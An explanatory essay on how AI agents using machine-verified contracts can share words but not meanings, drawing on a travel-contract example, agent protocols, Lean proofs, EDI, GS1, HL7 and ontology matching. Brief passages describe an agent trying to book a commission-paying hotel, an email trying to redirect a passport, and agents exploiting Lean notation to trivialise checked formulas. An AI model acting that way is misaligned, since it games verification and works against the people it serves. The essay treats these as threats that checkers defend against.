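# Shared meaning in machine-verified agreements between AI agents

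## What a machine checks in an agreement, and where meaning comes in

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person or an organization, for example by booking a flight, paying an invoice or settling a delivery date with a supplier's agent. Most agents today run on a large language model, a system trained on text, which reads instructions, plans the steps and calls other software to carry them out. When two agents deal with each other on behalf of different people, each side wants some assurance that the other will do what it promised. One way to provide this is a machine-verified agreement, in which the parties write down formal conditions and a program called the checker decides whether those conditions hold, so neither side has to trust the other's agent. But the checker works only on what the parties wrote, and they can sign the same words while expecting different things.

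Agents can mean different things by the same word because they sort the world in different ways. An agent's ontology is the set of concepts, and relations among them, that it uses to describe its domain. A programmer may have written the ontology down (a room belongs to a hotel, a hotel is a kind of lodging), or a model may have acquired it in training, in which case nobody can inspect it directly. A term, here, is any word or predicate in the agreement whose application to a case affects who owes what. A term's extension, for a given agent, is the set of cases to which that agent applies it. Suppose a travel agency's agent counts a serviced flat with a key box as a hotel, while a family's agent counts only places with a staffed desk. Both write "hotel" and parse each other's messages without error, but the extensions differ. This is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the agents' concepts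 do not correspond one to one, even where their words do.

### A travel contract

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a scheme for machine-verified agreements and illustrates it with one running example. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent, which may well favour the agency's business partners. So the parties sign a contract in a formal language, and the agency's agent can handle the money, passport and bookings only through a fixed list of tools. With every tool call, it must supply a proof that the call will not violate any clause. The proof is a chain of logical steps that a small program checks, and the call runs only if the check succeeds.

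Three clauses must hold at every instant. With *x* for the records of the task, they are:

- *spent*(*x*) ≤ 2,000 EUR, fees included;
- *disclosed*(*x*) ⊆ {consulate}, so the passport goes to one designated consulate and nowhere else;
- *rating*(*h*) ≥ 7 out of 10 for every hotel *h* in the list of bookings.

A model rates each hotel from photos and reviews, and both parties fix the model and its prompt at signing. The paper calls such a procedure an expert. "Appointed judge" describes its role better, since the parties agree to treat its verdict as final, whether a model or a person gives it. A separate 300 EUR is held in escrow, outside both parties' control. Once the records contain a confirmed booking for each of nights 1, 2 and 3 and a granted visa, the agency can claim the escrow without further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the money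 goes back.

In the paper's sample session, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The call fails because the records hold no rating for that hotel. The judge then rates it 5, and a second request for a rating returns the same stored 5. Another hotel gets an 8, and the agent books it for 900 EUR. An e-mail that claims to come from the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to a new address, and the call to send it there fails. An early claim for payment also fails because the visa is still pending. The checker blocks the first hotel and the new address by comparing a rating with 7 and an address with a list, without having to detect a bribe or a fraud. The paper proves that the clauses hold whatever the agent tries, provided that the proof checker is sound, the software runs as specified and the formal models of the tools cover everything the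 tools can do.

### How a clause can hold and a party still be disappointed

The proof concerns records, and the parties care about the world. The authors give this gap a precise form. Let *s* be the recorded state and *w* the world, and let *ρ*(*w*, *s*) mean that *s* is a valid description of *w*. Let *C*(*s*) mean that the records satisfy the clauses, and *Safe*(*w*) that the world is as the parties wanted it. The guarantee reaches the world only if the records stay valid as things change, which the authors call fidelity, and if

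*ρ*(*w*, *s*) and *C*(*s*) together imply *Safe*(*w*),

which they call adequacy. A mathematician can prove that implication once all three predicates are on paper. Whether *Safe* captures what the family wanted is a question the parties have to answer for themselves, and it comes up differently depending on what the checker relies on.

The checker uses arithmetic to enforce the budget. Before the system asks a payment provider for a single-use card, for example, it records the card's spending limit in a ledger. The clause caps the sum of these limits at 2,000 EUR, and the provider keeps each charge within its limit, so the charges cannot exceed 2,000 EUR in total. The sum itself is beyond dispute, and the only possible misunderstanding is about which payments it includes. It excludes the escrow, so a family that meant "the whole trip costs us at most 2,000, agency included" can end up paying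 2,300 without any breach. A city tax that the hotel collects in cash would not appear in the ledger either.

The payment condition also rests on records, and it is easier to misunderstand. The contract's formula requires only that some hotel be booked for each night, so three hotels in three different towns would satisfy it. "Booked" can mean either that a service issued a confirmation or that the hotel is still holding the room. Ciliberto and colleagues resolve this by storing each confirmation with an expiry date. They read the record as true if the service did confirm the reservation until that date and, as long as the date has not passed, the hotel is holding the room. Authenticating the message establishes who sent it but is no evidence that the room is being held. Even with the stricter reading, the guarantee covers only the moment when payment begins, so a confirmation that lapsed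 the next morning would satisfy it, although the family presumably wanted a room on the night of each stay.

The passport clause relies on an identifier. The checker compares the recipient with the single approved entry, and little can go wrong as long as both parties take that entry to mean the same office. But the family may have meant that only consular staff would see the document. If the consulate hands its applications to an outside contractor, no record in the system changes, so the check still passes.

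For the hotels, the checker relies on the appointed judge's score, so nobody can argue that a hotel with a stored score of 8 falls short of the required 7. The family can still arrive at a hotel that scores well on photos and reviews but stands above a nightclub. A hotel could also, according to the paper, write its description to win a good score without being desirable. The paper suggests that the parties test the judge on borderline and adversarial examples before signing, specify what evidence it receives, and limit repeated requests for a better verdict. The judge's scoring may also change if the vendor replaces the model behind it.

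Ciliberto and colleagues write, "An enforceable agreement need not be the agreement its parties intended." Their example is a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that the dates and destinations match, so every call passes the checker even though the trip is unusable. They also warn that one party may propose clauses that are consistent but unexpectedly favorable to itself. They propose a "formalizer" agent that would draft clauses from the parties' wishes, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that comply but that nobody wants, so that the parties see them before they sign. They have proved their theorems about enforcement and put them through a proof checker, but they leave building and validating the formalizer to later work, so there is little evidence yet that its clauses would match what the parties intended.

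### Four grades of "the same meaning"

*V_A*(*t*, *x*) is agent A's yes-or-no verdict on whether the term *t* applies to the case *x*, and *V_B*(*t*, *x*) is agent B's. These verdicts let us distinguish four grades of shared meaning.

- Same word: both agents use the string *t*. Nothing follows about their verdicts.
- Same verdicts on the cases tried: *V_A*(*t*, *x*) = *V_B*(*t*, *x*) for every *x* in some finite set of test cases.
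- Same extension: the equality holds for every case that could come up, tried or not.
- Same internal concept: the agents also reach their verdicts by the same route. One program might pick out equilateral triangles by measuring sides and another by measuring angles. Their extensions coincide in every possible case, although the programs compute different things.

In the passport clause, the agents only need to use the same word for the consulate, provided that someone outside both agents has tied that word to one thing, as an official list of consulates does. For "disclose", they must also agree on the word's extension, meaning which acts it covers, such as whether it includes what the consulate does afterwards.

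The budget requires both parties to apply "spent" to the same cases, as the 300 EUR in escrow shows. This is easy because a written rule that both can read determines what enters the ledger. They must also apply "booked" to the same cases, which is harder because its rule depends on how a hotel behaves.

When a contract appoints a judge, the agents' own extensions play no part in enforcement. Each party only has to predict the judge's verdicts well enough to be willing to sign, which means reaching the same verdicts as the judge on the cases that party has tried. It takes a risk on other cases. If the contract instead asked for "a hotel suitable for a family" and appointed no judge, each agent would have only its own verdict, and a dispute would be ruled out only if their extensions were the same.

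No clause in the travel contract requires the two agents to share an internal concept. If they did share one, though, that would be a reason to expect their agreement on the cases already tried to carry over to untried ones.

### What agent protocols standardize

The protocols through which agents talk mostly standardize the form and order of messages, not the meaning of their content. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), from the early 1990s, labels each message with the kind of act it performs, such as ask or tell. Its successor, FIPA-ACL, gives every message a formal structure with fields for sender, receiver and content, according to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026). FIPA-ACL also had a field that named an ontology. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues,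 2025) calls that field merely a label, because two agents that did not already hold the identical ontology had no mechanism for bringing theirs into line. The field let agents use the same name for a vocabulary but did not ensure that they gave its terms the same meanings.

The protocols of the language-model era dropped the heavy formal ontologies. MCP (Model Context Protocol), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A2A (Agent-to-Agent), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to one another. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, gives the example of a tool that offers a function called book_flight over MCP. The tool can publish which inputs the function takes and their types, but nothing in the protocol ensures that the caller and the tool agree on what booking a flight involves or treat odd cases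 alike. A2A also prescribes no vocabulary, but it lets an agent ask a clarifying question before it acts.

The survey sorts what a protocol provides into three layers. The communication layer delivers the message, the syntactic layer lets the receiver parse it, and the semantic layer concerns whether both sides interpret it the same way. An agent can receive and parse "Book a flight to Springfield" and still pick the wrong state. Within the semantic layer, the survey looks for three mechanisms: ways to clarify meaning, to keep a shared context, and to verify that an action fits the intention. Most of the 18 protocols are fairly mature in the lower two layers, but only a few, among them A2A, Agora and PXP, give relatively explicit semantic support. MCP defines none of the three mechanisms.

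These are the authors' own ratings on a three-step scale, based mainly on official specifications, so they show what the protocols provide for, not how well agents understand each other in practice. A capable model may ask "which Springfield?" without any protocol prompting it. The authors complain that developers are left to handle meaning in prompts and wrappers, which differ from one system to the next. Sander and colleagues examined nine protocols in active use and found two that negotiate message schemas while running. This helps, but a schema fixes the fields of a message and their types, and it can leave open what a value such as "booked" covers.

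Fleming and colleagues propose a semantic layer in which agents first agree on a machine-readable definition of a task and then check each request against it. On a sample of ambiguous questions, Claude Sonnet answered 33% correctly when it had to guess and 51% with the full procedure, which included a clarifying exchange and a list of candidate readings. With the exchange but not the list, the figure fell to 35%. On flight bookings the list made no difference (72% either way), because noticing that a customer has named no airline takes no special knowledge. The test was a single run, and the simulated partner always answered clarifying questions correctly, so real gains would probably be smaller. Still, the results suggest that asking questions is not enough when spotting an ambiguity takes knowledge of the domain.

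### A comparison with computer-checked proof

Mathematicians now face the same division between what a machine checks and what people must confirm, but they have one large advantage: they draw their definitions from Mathlib, the mathematical library of Lean. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, and the proofs in the travel contract are also written in it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason for using Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later.

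*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) goes through four criteria, three of which machines checked. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. The fourth criterion, that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, rests on human judgment. The statement is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported the formalization a year earlier, when no proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit one, an assurance that few contract terms offer.

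A formal statement can easily fail to say what it was meant to say. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example in which two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* ≥ 3. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, which the theorem as people normally understand it excludes, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert spots this at once, but errors in longer statements are harder to spot. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the formal and informal versions in that release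 diverge, some of them subtly.

When Mathlib lacks the definitions a formal statement needs, it is harder to be confident that the statement means what it should. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post on Xena mentions no one who claims to have checked all of them carefully, and says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A mistaken definition would usually have made the theorem false, and so unprovable. A proof that a contract has been satisfied doesn't give the same assurance, because a badly worded clause is often easier to satisfy than the one the parties intended.

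An agent can also make the checked statement mean something different from the written one. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a Lean submission system in which agents exploited changes to notation that could make a formula that looked demanding trivial. The program that enforces the travel contract therefore builds each statement itself from the definitions the parties signed, and never accepts the agent's version.

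That protects the definitions but does not supply them. A number theorist who wants to know what Alpöge proved can look up Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which is the same for every user. The family's agent and the agency's agent have no such library for "hotel" or "booked". Ciliberto and colleagues hope to build up something similar from reviewed contract templates and reusable modules for recurring operations such as payments, document access and bookings. A booking module could define once what a confirmation records, though both parties would still have to adopt the same module.

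## Adopting a common vocabulary: EDI, GS1 and HL7

Businesses and hospitals began building shared vocabularies for their computers decades ago. An agent that has to place an order, name a product or report a blood test can often adopt a vocabulary that a standards body already maintains.

Adopting a common vocabulary can reduce the number of mappings (lists of correspondences between two vocabularies) that organizations need. If 20 organizations each use their own vocabulary and any two of them may need to deal with each other, they need a mapping for every pair, or 20 × 19 / 2 = 190. If each organization instead maps its vocabulary to one standard, they need only 20. A new organization then adds one mapping instead of 20.

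But every message now passes through two mappings, from the sender's vocabulary to the standard and from the standard to the receiver's. If each mapping is right for 95% of terms and the errors are independent, only about 90% of terms come through correctly. Distinctions that the standard lacks are lost even when both mappings are correct. The count also holds only if all 20 organizations interpret the standard in the same way, and in practice they often don't.

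### EDI

Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of orders, invoices and other business documents as structured messages between companies' computers. Most companies in North America use a family of messages called X12, and most elsewhere use EDIFACT, which the United Nations maintains. Both specify the sequence of a message's parts, called segments, and the codes allowed in them. In X12, for example, message 850 is a purchase order, and its PO1 segment describes one line of goods.

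The standards leave most segments optional so that they can suit every trade. GS1's *EANCOM 2002 S3 ORDERS Purchase order message* (2016), a version of the EDIFACT order for consumer goods, lists 98 segments, of which only seven are always mandatory. One gives the order's type and number, another gives its date, and the other five mark where parts of the transmission begin and end. Even the group of segments that lists the goods is optional, so an order that lists no goods would still fit the message structure.

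Large buyers fill this gap with implementation guides, which tell suppliers how to use the standard when dealing with them. Walmart's *850 Purchase Order* is written for suppliers that ship directly to customers. It covers four segments that X12 makes mandatory and marks another twelve, all optional in X12, as "Must use". Walmart also gives some fields meanings that their names do not suggest. Its sample order is for one toy lightsaber, and a field called "Unit Price" near the top holds 41.28, which is the total for the order: 33.63 for the toy, 5.97 for shipping and 1.68 for tax. Further down, a second field with the same name and X12 element number holds 23.50, presumably what Walmart pays the supplier. A program written for X12 but not for Walmart's guide would read both numbers without error and could easily take 41.28 for the price of the toy.

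X12 has a code, ZZ, that means "Mutually Defined". Walmart puts it on segments for marketing, returns and delivery messages. It always sends these segments but tells suppliers not to use them. The order also always includes an internal vendor number that, according to the guide, has no use.

Other buyers and trades have their own guides. The Defense Logistics Agency's *850 Purchase Order* (2011), for suppliers to the US military, uses its own "Must Use" and "Not Used" labels and rules out the currency segment. ITEK's *ORDERS* (2025) covers the German plumbing and building-services trade. It starts from a 1996 edition of EDIFACT and adds labels such as "required", "advised" and "not used" to EDIFACT's own "mandatory" and "conditional".

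Damsgaard and Truex (2000), in *Binary trading relations and the limits of EDI standards*, argue that this is unavoidable because trading partners renegotiate an EDI standard each time they use it. The firms that apply the standard must therefore understand it differently from the institution that publishes it. They conclude that EDI can never become an "Esperanto" of business, and that a standard should supply a basic grammar for partners to adapt. The guides above fit this argument well, although the paper relies on selected cases, which cannot show how common the problem is. A supplier with 20 large customers may have to keep track of 20 readings of one message, but each customer has only one, and it is written down. An agreement between two agents should therefore name the buyer's guide and its version, since "X12 850" alone leaves much of the message's meaning open.

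### GS1

GS1 is the organization behind the barcode numbers on groceries. Much of its vocabulary consists of names for particular things, such as the Global Location Number (GLN) for a company or place and the Global Trade Item Number (GTIN) for a product. Under *EANCOM® 2002 S3, Edition 2016* (2016), GS1's version of EDIFACT, trading partners first exchange a message that ties each GLN to a name, address, contact persons and bank accounts. They must use the GLN in later messages, and both sides can look it up, just as the travel contract's checker looks up the approved consulate.

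Products are harder to name because they change. GS1's *GTIN Management Standard* (2023) requires a new number for a changed product if customers or trading partners are expected to tell the new version from the old, if the law or liability requires the maker to disclose the change, or if the change substantially affects how the product is shipped, stored or received. Ten rules apply these criteria. Any change in the declared contents requires a new number, so a pack that goes from 14 diapers to 12 gets one. If a manufacturer prints holiday trees on a tissue box for two months, the box keeps its number but the case that holds the boxes gets a new one.

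The rule for recipes leaves more to the manufacturer. A new recipe requires a new number only if it changes the legally required information on the package and the brand owner expects customers to distinguish the two versions. GS1's examples include adding nuts, which introduces an allergen, and halving the sugar to sell the product as "low sugar". But a manufacturer that swaps one listed ingredient for another, and does not expect customers to care, may keep the old number unless local law is stricter. A shopper's agent could then order by GTIN and receive a product with exactly that GTIN that contains an ingredient the shopper avoids. The GTIN reflects the brand owner's judgment of what counts as the same product, which may differ from the buyer's.

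Even a rule with a figure in it can be unclear. A change of more than 20% in any dimension or in gross weight requires a new number, but the rule does not specify whether the percentage is of the old value or the new one. One example gives a detergent box's growth from 7.6 to 10.64 cm in height as 40%, which is correct relative to the old height. Another gives an increase from 0.34 to 0.68 kg as 50%, which is correct only relative to the new weight. The 50% is probably a slip, and both products need a new number either way. But the choice matters for a box that grows from 10 to 12.3 cm, a change of 23% relative to the old height and 19% relative to the new one.

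A product's number also leads to a record of its size, weight and other attributes, and companies' copies of that record can differ. GS1 UK's *Data Crunch Report* (2009) compared the data held by Britain's four largest supermarkets with the data of four big suppliers: Nestlé, Unilever, Procter & Gamble and Mars. It found inconsistencies in over 80% of instances. GS1 UK, which promotes the remedy, put the cost to the industry at £700 million or more over five years.

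GS1 UK later launched productDNA, a single catalog with an agreed definition for each attribute, so that several retailers can use the same record. After a year, the organization found that one in three products had failed an independent physical check. According to KamCity's *A Third Of New Grocery Product Data Found To Be Inaccurate*, a logistics company checked each product's weight, dimensions and on-pack information. Although suppliers and retailers had agreed on what "weight" meant, many recorded weights or other details were still wrong, and a checker that reads only the catalog would accept them.

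### HL7

HL7 (Health Level Seven) publishes standards for exchanging medical records. It defines interoperability as an exchange that "preserves shared meaning" between people or machines. Under a stricter working definition, a computer must be able to take in statements from another "without prior negotiation" and still run its queries and decision support on them reliably. Two agents that meet for the first time would need something close to this stricter kind of interoperability.

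HL7 version 2, from the late 1980s, represents a record as lines of text called segments, each divided into fields. A hospital can add its own segments, with names that begin with Z, for anything the standard lacks. This made the standard easy to adopt, but a Z segment has meaning only for sites that have agreed on one. Other systems will normally skip it.

With version 3, HL7 tried to prevent such differences by deriving every message from one reference model, an abstract scheme for representing clinical information. The part that became widely used is a format for documents such as discharge summaries. A set of templates for this format, called C-CDA, became the main US standard for exchanging documents under the second stage of a federal program that paid doctors and hospitals to use electronic records. The templates share a model, but many of their elements are optional.

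FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which HL7 has developed since 2011, breaks a record into small units called resources, such as a patient or an observation, and sends them in common web formats. Its designers expected countries to need different things, and *BabelFSH* describes extensibility and adaptability as dominant considerations in its design. A country or hospital network can write a profile, which narrows a resource by making some elements compulsory or limiting the codes they allow. It can also define an extension, which adds an element. Some extensions change the meaning of the rest of a record, for instance by negating it. FHIR requires a program that does not recognize one of these to reject the record or warn the user, so the program cannot skip the extension as it would a Z segment. For everything else, two systems that both use FHIR share only what their profiles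 have in common.

HL7 leaves most of the medical vocabulary to separate code systems. LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) covers laboratory tests and other observations, and SNOMED CT covers clinical concepts such as diagnoses and findings. A FHIR record can store each code with the name of its code system, which makes it clear that "2339-0" is LOINC's code for glucose in blood. But many hospital systems are older than FHIR. *FHIR Data Mapping Quality Assessment* notes that connecting them often requires translating between data formats and between code systems such as LOINC and SNOMED CT.

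### How well medical exchange has worked

In *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014) tested C-CDA documents just before the format came into general use. They contacted 107 organizations and collected 91 documents from 21 software applications, most of them certified for the federal program. They inspected one document from each application by hand, checking seven areas such as allergies and medications, and counted each problem only once per area. They found 615 errors and variations, about 29 per document.

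The largest group, 161, came from optional elements that some vendors filled in and others left out. Another 142 came from misused or missing codes. In one document, the code for an allergy stood for penicillin while the text next to it named codeine. Some documents recorded an allergy to "aspirin 81 mg oral tablet" where the code should have been for aspirin, so a receiving program would need extra logic to work out that other aspirin products are also a risk. Other differences broke no rule. Two documents said a patient should take a drug every day, but one expressed the interval in hours and the other in days.

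D'Amore and colleagues ran the same 21 documents through two automatic tools. The official validator, which checks a document's structure, found no errors in ten of them. A scorecard that one of the researchers had built, which checks things like the correct use of codes and units, gave the documents an average of 63%, with scores from 23% to 100%. The two sets of results were uncorrelated (R² below 0.01). The researchers had expected this because the tools check different things, but it means that passing the official validator was no evidence that a document used its codes properly.

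The vendors took part voluntarily and supplied records of fictional patients, so the figures do not describe real hospital traffic. The researchers thought real documents would have more problems. According to SMART Health IT, the project behind the study, vendors later confirmed its findings to a federal working group.

Code systems have a similar problem, because laboratories have to choose the codes. LOINC has more than 104,000 codes, according to *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers*, and was developed largely apart from commercial laboratory systems, so each laboratory must map its own test names to it. Each code combines six attributes, including the substance measured, the type of sample and the period of observation. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* explains that a laboratory's system rarely holds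 all six in one place. The test may be called just "glucose", with the sample in another field and the device in a third.

*Encoding laboratory testing data* compares the LOINC codes that five US medical centers used for 331 tests with the codes that the test equipment makers recommended. The codes differed for 136 tests (41%), and the rate varied between centers by more than chance would explain. The sample is small, and a mismatch does not by itself show who chose the wrong code. Whichever code is wrong, a program that searches for one will miss results recorded under the other.

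A new version of a code system can also invalidate mappings that were correct. *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* found that several codes were affected when laboratories in Taiwan moved from version 2.50 to 2.64, in some cases because LOINC had changed an attribute without creating a new code.

The best figures for FHIR are about access. In a 2022 survey cited in *New Horizons for Consumer-Mediated Health Information Exchange*, 87% of US hospitals let patients access their records from apps through a programming interface, and 60% let patients submit data that way. Doctors had a less positive experience of information exchange in general. *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, a national US survey, found that fewer than a third often received outside information automatically in their own system, and these physicians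 frequently reported that it was hard to find or use.

Recent work still treats data consistency as an unsolved problem. *Approaches to Collect Comprehensive Electronic Patient Data Across Multiple Providers and Payers* calls for automated tests of whether FHIR interfaces, especially those of private insurers, conform to the standard, so that each research team does not have to sort out the data by itself. *Success and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations* points out that an interface must capture the required data elements to be certified in the United States, but that this is only the first step toward exchange. None of this work measures how often a program that receives a FHIR record reads it as the sender meant it, which is what someone drawing up an agreement would most want to know.

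### A number in the wrong unit

The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter shows that two parties can share an explicit definition and still fail. The orbiter fired small thrusters from time to time to keep its flywheels within their working range, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Ground software at Lockheed Martin, which had built the spacecraft, calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing. Navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used these figures to work out the spacecraft's path.

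According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for the thruster data file required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-force seconds. The navigators' software therefore read an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, as 10 newton-seconds. Every value was a valid number in the right place, but every firing appeared to be 4.45 times weaker than it was. The firings also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, so the error built up over the nine-month flight. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars on its first approach. Later estimates put the true height at 57 km, and the spacecraft could not have survived below 80 km. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put the orbiter's cost at $125 million.

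The teams found and fixed errors in the file, but only errors of format, which had kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months. Within a week of receiving correctly formatted files, in April 1999, the navigators noticed that the figures seemed to understate the effect of the firings. They could not easily confirm this, because the thrust acted mostly at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, and their measurements showed only motion along that line. The spacecraft itself calculated the same quantities in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. The board thought that an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake. It also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

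The same mistake could get past the checker in the travel contract. Suppose a payment provider issues a card with a limit of 1,900 pounds and the system records "1,900" in a ledger kept in euros. The checker would correctly prove that the total is below 2,000, but the family could be charged more than 2,000 EUR. Specifying the unit in the contract would not prevent this, just as the orbiter's file specification did not prevent its error. Sending the unit with every amount and having the checker reject any amount without one would help, though a sender can still attach the wrong unit. To catch that, someone has to compare the figure with an independent source, such as the card provider's statement.

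### Signs that a standard is shared in form only

Anyone who plans to rely on a standard can check which replies it provides after a message arrives. Walmart's guide for shipping notices describes two. The first, message 997, confirms that the notice complies with EDI rules. If Walmart's receiving or traffic software then finds missing or wrong data, it sends a message 824, and the supplier has 24 hours to correct the notice. If a standard provides only the first kind of reply, the sender cannot learn through it that the receiver was unable to use the content. Even an 824 may need a person to interpret it. Walmart's *824 Application Device* lists the error code "Other Unlisted Reason", followed by up to 60 characters of free text.

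Missing values in the C-CDA documents were also ambiguous. D'Amore and colleagues point out that the receiver could not tell whether nobody knew the answer, somebody had recorded it in a form the software could not export, or the software never filled in that element for any patient. An agreement that pays out when no allergy is on record, for example, would treat all three cases as "no allergy".

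Several vendors told the researchers that they had focused more on passing the official validator than on what doctors needed from the data. Almost all complained of having too few examples of how to express common clinical facts.

Private tables kept alongside the shared data are perhaps the clearest warning. Retailers did not trust their suppliers' figures, so their stores, warehouses and buyers had built up many spreadsheets and small databases of their own. The Grocer reported that this was why the inconsistent product data of 2009 had not crippled Britain's supermarkets. The vocabulary staff actually used was in those spreadsheets, so an agent with access only to the official record would have done worse than the people it replaced.

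### Where a shared standard has worked

Standards have worked best when their job was narrow. A location number only has to identify one company or place, so its meaning does not depend on judgment, and both parties can look it up. Clinical codes have to cover almost anything a doctor or laboratory might record, which makes a dependable place to look them up even more important. When D'Amore and colleagues did their study, no authority hosted all the code lists that C-CDA uses, so their scorecard relied on unofficial copies.

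Testing the content has also helped. GS1's *The data quality journey of chocolate and candy giant Mars Wrigley* describes how poor product data kept distributors and vendors from certifying the company in the mid-2000s. By GS1's own account, the company adopted GS1's rules for assigning numbers and measuring packages, then synchronized its data with its partners, and its accuracy is now close to 100%. GS1 US's *Driving Product Data Quality by the Numbers* (2022) describes how the retailer Target counts the issues per item in its product data and aims for none on new products. Target's system corrects a value automatically only when other data determine the right value with certainty.

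Finally, a common vocabulary needs somebody with the power to insist on one reading. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* reports that the US government spent more than $30 billion to spread electronic health records, and that the share of hospitals using them rose from under 10% to over 80% in about five years. But the government got what its certification tested, which was mostly the structure of the documents. Walmart also checks content, and a supplier that reads "Unit Price" differently will soon be told. The supplier accepts Walmart's reading because it wants Walmart's orders. A family hiring a travel agency has no such power over the agency, and in most contracts the stronger party would choose the reading.

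## Mapping one agent's vocabulary onto another's

When neither agent can impose its vocabulary on the other, each can keep its own. Before they deal with each other, a program compares the two vocabularies and lists which terms correspond. Researchers call this ontology matching. They developed it mainly for jobs such as merging two companies' databases, where people can correct the list before anyone uses it. Two agents meeting for the first time need the list immediately and may have nobody to correct it.

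### What a mapping consists of

Shvaiko and Euzenat (2013), in *Ontology Matching*, define a correspondence as

⟨*id*, *e*₁, *e*₂, *r*⟩,

where *id* is an identifier, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are entities from the two vocabularies, and *r* is the relation between them, such as "equals", "is narrower than", "is broader than" or "is disjoint from". A mapping is a set of correspondences. In their example, one shop's "Book" is broader than another shop's "Monograph". Equality means that the two terms have the same extension. "Narrower" means that every case of *e*₁ is also a case of *e*₂, but not necessarily the other way round.

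Most matching programs give each correspondence a confidence between 0 and 1. According to *Ontology alignments*, a page by the French research group Exmo, these values usually express a preference between two correspondences. A confidence of 0.9 therefore need not mean that a correspondence has a 90% chance of being right.

### How a program chooses the pairs

In a hypothetical example, a seller's system marks each order "packed", then "delivered", then "invoiced", and sets "delivered" when the carrier takes the goods. A buyer's system uses "ordered", "shipped" and "delivered". It sets "shipped" when the carrier reports the pick-up and "delivered" when the warehouse has unloaded the goods. Both systems hold records of the same 200 past orders. A program that maps the seller's vocabulary onto the buyer's has to find the buyer's counterpart to the seller's "delivered".

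Matching starts with the labels. One common measure counts the fewest single-letter changes needed to turn one word into the other, divides by the length of the longer word and subtracts the result from 1. The two "delivered" labels are identical and score 1.0. Turning "delivered" into "shipped" takes six changes, so that pair scores 1 − 6/9 = 0.33. Many programs first simplify the words, for instance by cutting off endings. *How Does A Text Preprocessing Pipeline Affect Syntactic Ontology Matching?* (2024) reports that this can create false matches.

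The program then compares structure, meaning how each term relates to the others in its own vocabulary. Suppose it gives 1 to statuses in the same position in the sequence and 0.5 to statuses one step apart. The seller's "delivered" scores 1 with the buyer's "shipped", because both are the middle status, and 0.5 with the buyer's "delivered", which is one step later.

The program then compares shared instances, here the 200 orders. For 194 of them, the seller's "delivered" and the buyer's "shipped" have timestamps within an hour of each other, so this pair scores 0.97. The two "delivered" timestamps are that close for only four orders, all of them short trips, so that pair scores 0.02. The program needs the timestamps because all 200 orders end up "delivered" in both systems, and comparing only the lists of delivered orders would give the wrong pair a perfect score.

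| Seller's "delivered" compared with | buyer's "delivered" | buyer's "shipped" |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Structure | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Timestamps | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The right pair scores higher when the three comparisons have equal weight, but the wrong pair scores higher if labels get more than about 52% of the weight and the other two comparisons split the rest equally. Some systems instead have several matching programs vote. *OntoAligner-Ensemble* (2026) does this, then keeps the top candidate for each term.

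Finally, the program chooses which pairs to keep, often using each term only once. In a stable one-to-one matching, no two terms score higher with each other than with their assigned partners. *Open Ontologies* (2026) reports that this rule raised a program's score on a standard anatomy test from 0.182 to 0.832 out of 1, while changing the weights moved the score by less than 0.004. But that test offered almost no structural information to weigh. In the example, the weights decide the outcome, and once the program pairs the two "delivered" statuses, it can't pair the seller's "delivered" with "shipped".

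### How the wrong pair releases the money

Suppose the buyer puts 8,000 EUR in escrow, to be released when the order is "delivered" in the buyer's sense. The checker reads the seller's signed records and translates them with a mapping that treats the seller's "delivered" as the buyer's. On Monday the carrier collects the goods, and the seller's system records "delivered". The checker confirms the signature, the order number, the quantity and the status, then releases the money, although the truck isn't due until Thursday. If the goods disappear on the way, the buyer has paid for something that never arrived, even though every check passed. The agents might have disputed the mapping while they dealt with each other, but they had little reason to because both used the same word.

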